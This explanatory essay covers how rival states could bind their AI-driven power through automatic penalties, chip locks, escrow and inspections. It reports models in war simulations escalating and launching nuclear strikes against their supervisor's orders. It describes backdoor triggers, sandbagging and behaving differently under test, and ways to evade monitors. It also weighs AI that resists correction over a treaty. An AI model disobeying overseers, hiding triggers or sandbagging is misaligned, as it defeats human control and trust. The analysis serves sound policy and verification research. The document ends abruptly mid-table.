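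Shutting down A's AI has an advantage over a fine, which economic growth could make trivial. The shutdown takes away the strength that made cheating attractive, so the penalty can grow with the temptation. But A would keep its full strength if B attacked first, and might try to provoke B into doing so. A could also build new AI systems outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest suggest that the device might treat any such attempt as another trigger, although someone would first have to detect it.

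### Faking an attack and hiding one

Either state might try to fool these devices. What each would gain depends on the device:

| Device on A's side | How A could cheat | How B could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Fake an attack by B, to unlock the weapons | Hide its own attack, to keep the weapons locked |
| Automatic degradation | Hide its own first strike, to avoid the penalty | Fake a first strike by A, to disable A's assets |

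B might hide an attack by jamming communications so that the signal doesn't reach the device. A state that wants to fake an attack has to supply a signal that the device accepts as genuine, which may be much harder than jamming if the device relies on messages with secure digital signatures.

Patell and Guest point out that physical sensors can make an attack easier to fake than to hide. A state might produce a tremor or a radar echo that looks like an attack more easily than it could suppress every trace of a real one. So the designers cannot say which deception is easier until they have chosen the sensors.

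Even with more sensors, the states must still trade off false alarms against missed attacks. Suppose in any crisis, each sensor has a 1 percent chance of reporting an attack that did not happen and a 90 percent chance of detecting one that did. With two independent sensors, the states can let either one trigger the device or require both to agree.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real attack |
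|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | About 2% | 99% |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 81% |

For automatic degradation, A would want both sensors to agree, because a false alarm would disable its own assets. B would want either one to be enough, so that A could not escape punishment. For an active shield, A would want either sensor to be enough, so that its weapons unlocked whenever it was attacked, while B would want both to agree, so that an attack would be hard to fake. Each side would also favour whatever test it secretly knew how to fool, which would make the negotiations even harder.

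Simpler conditions would leave less room for deception. A missile that disables itself on entering B's airspace needs only its location, while a weapon that must determine whether a war has begun, and who began it, has to interpret a great deal of evidence. A state could still tamper with the missile's navigation, but the two sides would have a much clearer rule to inspect. The drawback is that A could not use the missile to retaliate against B's territory.

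### Sanctions that return automatically

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of a significant failure to comply, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under this "snapback" it could bring the old ones back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

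Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation with snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, because in both, a signal triggers a penalty unless someone stops it. But snapback began with a human complaint and depended on governments to enforce the sanctions. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most Security Council members said it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Even a penalty that nobody can veto may therefore have little effect on a country whose main partners refuse to apply it.

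A switch that cuts the power to A's data centres would not need anyone's cooperation, but it would allow no 30-day period to correct a mistake. Patell and Guest were unsure whether an automatic penalty should include an override. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might use the override to escape punishment, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning to his superiors. An automatic system connected to the same sensors might have retaliated. Schwartz and Horowitz use the case to warn that a future officer may trust the machine more than Petrov did, and that a fast enough machine may leave nobody time to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped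 about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the deaths from a mistaken missile strike could not be reversed.

AI might interpret sensor data better than the systems of 1983, but developers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on, and they often cannot explain why a trained model reached a decision. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks discussed in studies of AI in the nuclear domain.

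Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, review a simulation in which five language models acted as national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. These were general-purpose models playing a role, whereas a treaty device could use a much narrower program. The results are a reason not to let such models trigger automatic retaliation or penalties, but they do not show how often a purpose-built detector would fail.

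A false alarm would cause a doomsday machine to kill people at once. With an active shield, it would only unlock A's weapons, and A's leaders could still choose not to fire. With automatic degradation, it would weaken A even though A was innocent, perhaps just as B was preparing to attack. B might have caused the false alarm to weaken A before attacking.

Smaller penalties would make mistakes easier to survive. Schelling noted that a tank makes a poor threat against rioters, because they do not expect its crew to use its full force. The tank's designers protected it with a mildly electrified bumper, which worked automatically. Similarly, a treaty's automatic penalty might lock a few data centres for a week and shut down more if the evidence grew stronger. But a penalty mild enough to survive if imposed by mistake might not deter a state that expected to gain lasting dominance from its first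 strike.

### Extortion and races to commit first

A state that can bind itself to keep promises may also be able to bind itself to carry out threats. Suppose state A threatens to disable state B's satellites unless B pays it 20. Carrying out the threat would cost A 10 and B 30. If A's leaders keep control, B can refuse, because they would lose 10 and gain nothing by going ahead. If A instead hands the decision to a machine that will carry out the threat if B refuses, and that A cannot switch off, B does better to pay 20 than to lose 30.

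B could protect itself with a machine that never pays. If A learns of this before making its threat, it has no reason to threaten B, because it would lose 10 and gain nothing. But if both states switch on their machines before either learns of the other's, A loses 10 and B loses 30. Each state therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, described the commitment races problem in a 2019 essay. A player that binds itself early can force the others to adapt, so everyone is tempted to commit before thinking carefully. They may end up with commitments that clash or that they would have rejected on reflection. Learning more about a rival can even be a disadvantage, because a player who discovers that the rival has already committed has a reason to give way. AI systems might run such a race much faster than governments could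 follow.

Kahn had imagined something similar in 1960. In his "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", the United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program a computer to blow up the world if the Soviets violated the code. Kahn expected the Soviets to build their own machine, and the two countries to race to publish their codes first. The codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

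States could make their commitments conditional on each other, as in a program equilibrium, so that the commitments cannot conflict. This works only if neither state has already made an unconditional commitment. States could also agree to install their devices at the same time, which would remove the advantage of going first, as long as neither had begun in secret.

B could instead adopt a general policy of never giving in to extortion. If rivals believed it, they would have little reason to threaten B. But B would have to distinguish extortion from a legitimate penalty, and the two can look identical to a machine. Shutting down A's data centres might enforce a treaty that A signed freely or a demand that A accepted under threat. Patell and Guest worry that a state able to bind itself could invite this sort of pressure, because its rivals could demand that it install a permanent restriction.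 They suggest focusing on devices that suit reasonable commitments, such as respecting sovereignty, but are of little use for unreasonable ones.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked how to limit the damage when neither side backs down from its threats, without settling who should give way. Suppose states A and B delegate their disputes to AI agents, and in 10 percent of disputes neither agent backs down. If each state loses 100 in the resulting war, its average loss is 10 per dispute.

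Before the dispute begins, both states could tell their agents to treat a smaller loss exactly as they would have treated war. If neither side backed down, each state would lose an unmanned satellite worth 10 instead of fighting. The agents would bargain as before and reach deadlock as often, but the average loss would fall from 10 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement because neither state can end up worse off than it would have been under the original instructions. The states do not need to know how often their agents would reach deadlock.

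The method depends on both agents continuing to treat the satellite as if it were a war. State A could gain by secretly telling its agent the satellite's real value, because its agent would then hold out more often and B's agent would give way more often. Each state would therefore have to verify the other's instructions. The method also reduces harm only when a threat fails, so extortion remains as profitable as before when the victim gives in.

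### What governments have said about human control

Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have each publicly committed in some form to human control of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, describes a consensus among nuclear powers that, for now, the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation. That consensus looks less solid because Russia has made no such commitment and may still be running Perimeter.

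In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement included no way to verify compliance, but it is incompatible with a doomsday machine. An active shield could comply with it if the device only unlocked the weapons and a person still decided whether to fire. A launch would then require both the device's unlocking and human approval.

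In November 2026, after talks between President Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, and it might rule out a switch that shuts down a state's military data centres without human approval. The two governments could argue that people made the decision when they installed the switch. Without an agreed text, neither government can show the other which interpretation it accepted.

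## Stopping a government from removing its own constraint

Most of the devices described so far work only while their owner leaves them in place. Suppose A's government has trained its AI agents to keep its treaty with B and later wants to break it. It can do so without persuading the agents, by retraining them, switching to a model that never had the rule, or building a new model without it. *Treaty-Following AI* describes such agents as a self-executing commitment because they comply without anyone enforcing the treaty, but nothing in the agents makes A keep using them.

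Retraining the model is probably the easiest way for A to remove the constraint. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its trained refusals. As Patell and Guest point out, A may therefore have to show that its model had the rule when B inspected it and that nobody has changed the model since.

### Limiting what a system can do, or what it will do

Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for a step that makes it very hard or impossible for a state to dominate its rivals later. If B were sure that A had taken such a step, it could stop worrying about the intentions of A's current and future governments.

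A could give this guarantee about its systems' capabilities, by building AI that cannot design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. But these abilities may emerge on their own as a system becomes more capable in general. A would have to find and suppress them, which might also remove useful abilities.

The guarantee could instead cover propensities, meaning what a system does with the abilities it has. The system could design the weapon but would refuse to, even if its operator asked. Treaty-following agents are an example. A keeps a more useful system, but anyone who can remove the refusal can use the dangerous ability.

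Inventions are a problem for both guarantees, as they were for the sovereignty clause. Suppose A asks a perfectly compliant AI for cheaper factory robots, better batteries and faster ways to make electronics, none of which breaches the treaty. Without the AI's help, A's engineers then use the robots and batteries to mass-produce interceptors that can shoot down B's missiles, and B loses its ability to retaliate. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block too much useful research. The alternative is to limit the weapons themselves, as older arms control treaties do, and accept that a rule inside the AI covers only part of the danger.

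### The successor problem

AI systems already help develop the next generation of AI. State A could keep its promise about the current system and still use that system to build another without the rule.

Patell and Guest suggest that a system should help with AI development only if its successor would carry the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. They expect this to be extremely hard, because developers cannot yet steer even one generation reliably. The risk of failure would also grow with each generation. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations.

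The rule also depends on A needing the constrained system's help. A's engineers could work without it, or use an older model that never had the rule. They would be slower, so the guarantee gets stronger as AI research depends more on AI.

States could also agree to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check compliance with such restrictions. It helps inspectors that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Having few people to monitor will help less as AI takes over more of the research.

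### Locks inside the chips

A government can easily copy a model but not the chips it runs on, so some researchers want to build the constraint into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed case and monitors everything that goes in or out. If someone tries to open the case, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Under a treaty, the second processor might block any model that A and B had not both approved, including retrained models and successors.

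The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes the aim as a fully open design that could resist tampering even by states, which nobody has yet achieved. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated blog post, reports that an early prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, after about $4 million of funding, but that no flexHEG projects were active when the post appeared. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still placed flexHEGs and built-in off-switches among the mechanisms that need further research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that the chips would need another 4 years to spread widely enough. Work begun now would finish between about 2032 and 2034, which could be too late for B.

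A related device would make retraining harder by keeping the weights out of reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant box that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside. The module remains a proposal, and existing protections were not designed for sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. It is meant to prevent theft, and it would be harder to secure against a government that owns the building where it is kept.

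The US Congress is considering a much simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report from July, predicted that the Senate would add it to the annual defence bill. The Senate was still considering this in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking could be done, although the industry's trade group had called it "potentially infeasible". The law would help the United States keep track of chips abroad, but it would not limit what the American government does with its own chips.

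### Breaking a chip lock, or going around it

A's laboratories could work on the chips for years in A's own buildings. Ansari thinks a state could break into individual chips, but that breaking into thousands would cost too much. He worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run. He considers a lock good if tampering with it leaves evidence an inspector can find later.

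Whether testing a sample of chips is enough depends on what the state being checked wants to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that a state would need many compromised chips to train a forbidden model, but perhaps only one to extract a powerful model from the protected system. It could then run that model on chips without a lock. The paper proposes detailed testing of about one in every 1,000 finished devices. The chance of catching at least one compromised chip would be 63 percent if the state had compromised 1,000, about 10 percent if it had compromised 100, and 0.1 percent if it had compromised only one.

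The constraint also depends on who controls the chips' manufacturer. Many modern chips have a secure enclave, a sealed-off area that protects data and programs from whoever runs the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that this protection holds unless the data centre's operator and the chip's manufacturer work together to defeat it. A bank renting computers can reasonably assume they won't, but A's government may have the legal power to order both companies to cooperate.

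B would be safer if it made part of the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. They illustrate the added overhead as a rise from 5 percent to 10 percent. B could also build the sealed case for A's chips while A builds the case for B's, which would give each side a strong reason to build it well. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each side build the other's security processor, because the maker could hide a flaw that restricts the other side's chips in unexpected ways.

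A could also use chips that don't have the lock. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, all of which predate such a lock. They expect that states could keep control of registered and newly made chips, but that finding hidden chips would become impossible as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Aarne and Petrie hope to retrofit some of the old chips, but concede that a country with its own chip industry could start making chips without the lock. B would then be relying on A's word again, although A would need factories and time, and B might notice.

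### Keys, chips and deposits in other hands

Ansari describes proposals for a lock with several keyholders, in which a large training run starts only after every required party has approved it with a cryptographic signature, much as two officers must both act to launch a missile. He rates this as speculative, since no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen if a keyholder does not respond. A could get around the lock by stealing B's key or by training on chips that do not require one. B could abuse it by refusing to sign until A gave way on an unrelated dispute.

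As an alternative to unanimity, Petrie and colleagues would let a majority of governments approve an operation. If five governments held keys and any three could approve, B alone could not paralyse A. But A could then remove its constraint by winning over two of the others, perhaps by offering them a share of the gains.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Suppose A keeps 60 percent of its computing power abroad on these terms. An attack on B would leave A with 40 percent just as the war began. A could avoid the loss by capturing the site at the moment it attacked B, or by buying off the host beforehand. It could also build data centres at home until it no longer needed the chips abroad, so B should insist that A keep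 a set share of its computing power there, not a set number of chips. The arrangement is also risky for A, because the host might seize the chips even if A kept its promise.

The same logic applies to any asset in escrow, an arrangement in which an independent third party holds property for the parties to a deal. A would lose the deposit if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

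- If A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait for that date and then attack. Returning it several years after A reaches some level of AI capability would at least give B a known period in which to catch up or negotiate.
- Because of the power-shift problem, a fixed sum may become trivial. The deposit could grow with A's economy or consist of things AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects.
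- A state strong enough to dominate B may be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack, so A would have to strike both targets at once.

Chips have an advantage over money here because A can keep using them while they are in escrow, so it never needs them back, and because their value should rise with the value of AI.

### How large the penalty must be

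Patell and Guest use a simple model to work out how large the penalty must be. A's government is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive and values domination at *V_D*. B cannot tell which. A first accepts a penalty *m* that applies only if it dominates B. B then decides whether to start a war, in which each side would lose *c*. If B does not, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses how to use it.

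| | A refrains | A dominates B |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained government** | 0 | −*m* |
| **Aggressive government** | 0 | *V_D* − *m* |

An aggressive government refrains only if *V_D* − *m* is no greater than zero, so the condition is

*V_D* ≤ *m*.

If domination is worth 60, a penalty of 50 still leaves an aggressive government with a gain of 10, so B should expect it to seek domination. A penalty of 60 removes that gain, and both types of government then accept the penalty and keep the peace. B no longer needs to know which type it faces. A deposit in escrow must also be large enough to remove the gain.

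The model assumes that A always pays the penalty. If A expected to escape it half the time, *m* would have to be twice as large. *m* must also be large enough to deter the most aggressive government that might take office while the deal lasts. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when a state believes its survival is at stake. This is a serious objection to fines and deposits, but it has less force against a lock that removes the ability to dominate, because such a lock does not have to outweigh the gains from domination.

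The model also supports the earlier point that money spent in advance does not reassure B. Suppose war costs 20. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive government would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and also gain 60 from domination. So B learns nothing from the payment. The payment also does not affect A's later choice, because the money is already spent.

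Patell and Guest did find a case where a penalty on domination could reveal A's type. An aggressive government might fear that leaving its advantage unused would let a rival overtake it. If it would rather fight now than live with that fear, and the penalty is at least *V_D* + *c* (80 in the example), it will refuse the penalty and only a restrained government will accept. Advance spending fails even in this case, because a sum large enough to put off the aggressive government would make the restrained one prefer war as well.

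### Laws that bind the government at home

Domestic law is the easiest constraint to create and one of the easiest to remove. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could write its AI guarantees into official policy, with a public procedure for changing them, audits whenever someone removes one, and tight limits on who may use a model without it. A government bent on domination could repeal or ignore these rules, but doing so would cause delay and political trouble. More people would also have to know what it was doing, and any of them might object or leak it.

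Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the executive branch has read existing limits narrowly. It argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, and that its 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. A new law could also leave gaps. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-run attack might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

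Secrecy weakens the signal further. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress, and Patell and Guest think the exceptions could leave the rest uninformed indefinitely. They propose closing some of these exceptions. They also propose ending the special status that lets the Pentagon limit what it reports about its most secret programmes, for any of those programmes that use AI-derived weapons. B would find such laws more convincing if it had seen American courts and legislators stop a president before. In the model, the laws probably add a little to *m* but fall far short of *V_D* on their own.

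### A lock that also keeps out the repair crew

A lock that would satisfy B can make A's AI more dangerous to everyone. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains part of the reason. A system that pursues a goal has an incentive to resist anyone who wants to change that goal, because it would then achieve less of its current goal. Corrigibility is meant to overcome this resistance, and Anthropic asks for something similar in the constitution it published in January 2026. When aims conflict, its Claude models should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

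B wants A's AI to resist changes to one rule, the treaty, because a fully corrigible AI would let A's government remove it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a guarantee that passes from one generation to the next would probably mean deliberately suppressing the ability to change a system's goals.

As a rough illustration, suppose a permanent lock cuts the chance of war from 10 percent to 2 percent, and war would mean a loss of 20 units for A. The lock is then worth 1.6 units to A (0.08 × 20). If an uncorrectable flaw would mean a loss of 50 units, the expected loss from a flaw outweighs the lock's benefit once the chance of such a flaw exceeds 3.2 percent. Few developers could promise a lower chance than that with a new and very powerful system. This risk matters to B too, because a misaligned AI in A could also harm B.

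But some locks leave A free to make repairs. A deposit in escrow does, because A forfeits it for attacking B, not for retraining a model. Chips on foreign soil work the same way. A chip that runs only approved models still allows repairs, but A must wait for approval. The worst case is a lock inside the AI itself, where the system has to resist its own government over the treaty and obey it on everything else. Training might not confine the resistance to the treaty, and a system that had learned to protect one rule might protect others that its developers never intended.

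### Partial answers

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. Suppose the lock on A holds for five years. If B has caught up by then, it no longer needs the lock. If it hasn't, B faces the same choice in the fifth year as it does today, and may attack before the lock expires. A lock that renewed itself until both states agreed to end it would avoid this deadline, but would give B a permanent veto over removing it.

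Requiring joint consent for every change would let B block repairs, as it could in a jointly specified system. Instead, the rules could let A shut a system down or restrict it further at any time, and require B's consent only to restart it in a changed form or loosen a restriction. This would preserve shutdown, the most important safety measure, and B could accept it because B fears A's AI in operation. A would still lose the system's services while it waited for consent, which could be dangerous if they included A's defences. Aarne and Petrie consider related options for rules on chips, including approval by a supermajority, updates that expire, and a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

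States could also lock in bans on only a few acts, such as launching a first strike or running an unapproved model in a military data centre, and leave everything else open to correction. A mistake in a narrow rule would do less damage, and engineers could examine the rule more thoroughly before locking it. However, A would keep more ways to dominate B without breaking these bans, including the inventions described earlier. Of the three approaches, this one seems the most compatible with current safety practice, but it would reassure B only if A could not dominate B without the banned acts.

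An AI-enforced constraint might not weaken with age as human institutions do. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove the usual reasons institutions decay. Human rulers die and their successors reinterpret the rules, whereas a digital system can store exact copies of its goals, compare them and repair any errors. The paper concludes that an institution run by aligned AI could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A constraint agreed between two wary rivals would have much less power behind it, and either might find a way to break it within a few years. But if the two later put their combined forces behind a shared system, a badly worded clause from the original treaty could outlast both governments.

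## What a rival could check

A lock on A's AI reassures B only if B has grounds to believe that the lock exists and still works. With a treaty-following AI, B has to believe four things:

- The model has the rule, so it will refuse to breach the treaty even if A's government orders it to.
- This model is the one running in A's data centres.
- Nobody has changed it since B examined it.
- A has no other capable system hidden elsewhere.

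A can cheat by making any one of these false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheating government will target the check least likely to catch it, so the whole arrangement is only as strong as its weakest check. If three checks would each catch 99 percent of violations and the fourth only 30 percent, B should count on catching about 30 percent.

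### Testing whether the model has the rule

B could give the model thousands of orders that would breach the treaty and count how often it refuses. If it refused all of 3,000 orders, B could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, because a model that failed at that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of refusing every order (0.999 to the power of 3,000). Even that rate may be too high, because A's government can repeat its orders many times.

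The bound also applies only to situations like the ones B tested. B does not know what A's government will ask for in a crisis, and the experiments on Claude models showed that good behaviour in one kind of situation may not carry over to another. A deliberate exception is even harder to find. Suppose A has trained the model to ignore the treaty whenever an order contains a certain ten-digit number. If B puts a random ten-digit number into each of its 3,000 tests, its chance of including the right one is about three in ten million.

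Models can also suspect that they are being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests, since it might be just as suspicious in real use and behave the same way there. But B can't assume that, because a model trained to cheat could best avoid being caught by keeping the treaty whenever it suspected a test. B could make its tests more realistic by building them from records of the model's actual work, if A let it use them.

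Watching the model at work also has limits. A treaty-following agent might accept a job and then deliberately do it badly, for instance by searching less thoroughly than it could for breaches by its own side. Anyone reading its work could easily mistake this for an honest failure.

B could look for this by giving the agent matched jobs that differ only in whether they serve the treaty. Suppose the agent completes 16 percent of the ordinary jobs but only 10 percent of those that serve the treaty. B would need roughly 500 jobs of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap, and many more if the lapses were rarer.

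### Backdoors, and what interpretability adds

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build one using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The model checks every input for a valid signature and misbehaves only if it finds one. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an inspector who can query the model but not look inside it has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the same model without the backdoor. A's government, which has the key, could sign an order that makes the agent drop the treaty.

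Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some simple kinds of neural network, even an inspector with the weights and the training data could not detect the backdoor. That proof does not cover modern language models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deeper networks, but their method relies on a form of code scrambling that is still far too slow to use.

Some later results help the inspector. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The user asks the model several randomly altered versions of a question and combines the answers, so the trigger never reaches the model intact. The method works when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, and nobody has found such a pattern in whether an order breaches a treaty. In *Backdoor defense, learnability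 and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues studied the easier task of recognising the trigger when it arrives. They found efficient defences for some simple classes of model, but proved that no efficient defence exists for programs in general if common cryptographic assumptions hold.

These theorems mean that B cannot treat a clean inspection as proof, because a skilled cheat could hide such a backdoor. They don't show that any government has done so in a leading model.

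Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and it can catch things that questioning misses. In 2024, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models and found that a simple detector reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed.

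B would therefore want the weights and the training data, which are among A's most valuable secrets. Even that access might not be enough. The researchers in these experiments had not trained their models to defeat tools that read internal activity, but a government that knew which tools B planned to use could keep training its model until those tools found nothing.

### Matching the running model to the one B inspected

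Even if B is satisfied with the model it examined, it still has to know that A is using that model and not another. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) observes. A chip that ran a forbidden model yesterday looks the same as one that did not. B therefore needs evidence collected while the chips are working.

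Several groups have proposed ways to collect it. Baker and colleagues surveyed the options, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, worked out what different treaties would need. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched a complete system for two hostile states. Their ideas would fit together roughly like this:

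1. A puts the approved model's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives B the result. This fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but changing even one of them would produce a different fingerprint.
2. A loads the weights into a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm the fingerprint and run B's tests, and only the results leave the building.
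3. Engineers from both states inspect the data centres where A will use the model. They check the wiring and attach network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing along a cable. Cameras and guards then watch for tampering.
4. While the model works, the taps turn the traffic into hashes and send these to B. A stores the full records.
5. B picks some hashes at random. A has to bring the matching records into a sealed computing facility, where computers check them against the hashes, run the approved model again on the same input and compare the two outputs.
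6. Sensors measure how much power the chips draw. If they have drawn much more than the recorded work requires, A may be running something else.

Because B already has the hashes, A cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones B wants to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre in this way. The design also does not need a chip that both states trust, which Cankaya doubts anyone could provide. Instead, each state uses computers it made itself and compares its results with the other's, and A can examine everything B's equipment sends out.

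A could try to swap in a model retrained to drop only the treaty rule. On ordinary work, this model might give the same answers as the approved one, so comparing outputs would not reveal the swap. Cankaya therefore suggests also recording hashes of the model's intermediate calculations, which would differ even between two very similar models. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the engineers would have to remove this variation or decide how much to allow.

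### How much sampling can catch

Re-running takes little compute because B needs to check only a small sample. If A sent 1 percent of its jobs to an unapproved model, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those jobs. Cankaya points out that this favours the inspector, since a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time.

Random sampling is good at exposing a long secret training run, or a second model that A uses every day, but it can't stop a single decisive act. If the only forbidden job is one order among a million, 10,000 random checks have a 1 percent chance of including it. Even if a check did include it, B would only find out afterwards, when A might already have disabled B's defences.

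A re-run can also disagree with the record because of an honest error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a chip's memory. If this happened once in a million re-runs and B did 10,000 a day, B would see a false alarm about every 100 days. A guilty government could blame its own mismatches on such errors. Cankaya wants the two states to measure the normal error rate before the treaty takes effect and to agree on steps that end in a clear finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and then demand a temporary pause at the data centre.

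B must also recheck the system whenever A changes it, because even a legitimate update makes B's earlier tests out of date. The same would be true of a jointly specified system. The fingerprint has to cover the instructions and software around the model as well as its weights, because a new line of instructions can change how the model behaves.

### Evidence from the chips themselves

A chip can also supply evidence directly through attestation, a signed record from hardware or software of which program or model is running. The chip starts up only if its basic software is approved, and it holds a secret key that its owner cannot read. B sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a message, signed with that key, containing the number and the fingerprint of the model in its memory. The random number stops A from replaying an old answer.

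Some leading chips already have the necessary features, called confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues doubt these features would withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology and the security hardware beneath it. Designers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

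Harack and colleagues describe a possible test that depends less on secret keys. B would send a chip a puzzle that only a machine with the approved model already in memory could solve within about 50 milliseconds. Loading a model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running a different one would answer too late. B could challenge all of A's declared chips at once to prevent A from using a chip that runs the approved model to answer for one that doesn't. No one has yet designed a suitable puzzle.

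A zero-knowledge proof would be the neatest solution. This cryptographic method would let A prove that a particular model produced an output without revealing anything else about the model. However, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that such proofs still need too much computing power for most uses in AI, and Cankaya treats them as a possible later replacement for re-running.

### How ready the technology is

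Parts of the system exist only as prototypes. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The largest AI projects use hundreds of thousands of chips, and nobody has tested such a system at that scale against a state trying to defeat it.

| What B would rely on | Readiness |
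|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Usable at short notice, but of uncertain reliability (Baker and colleagues) |
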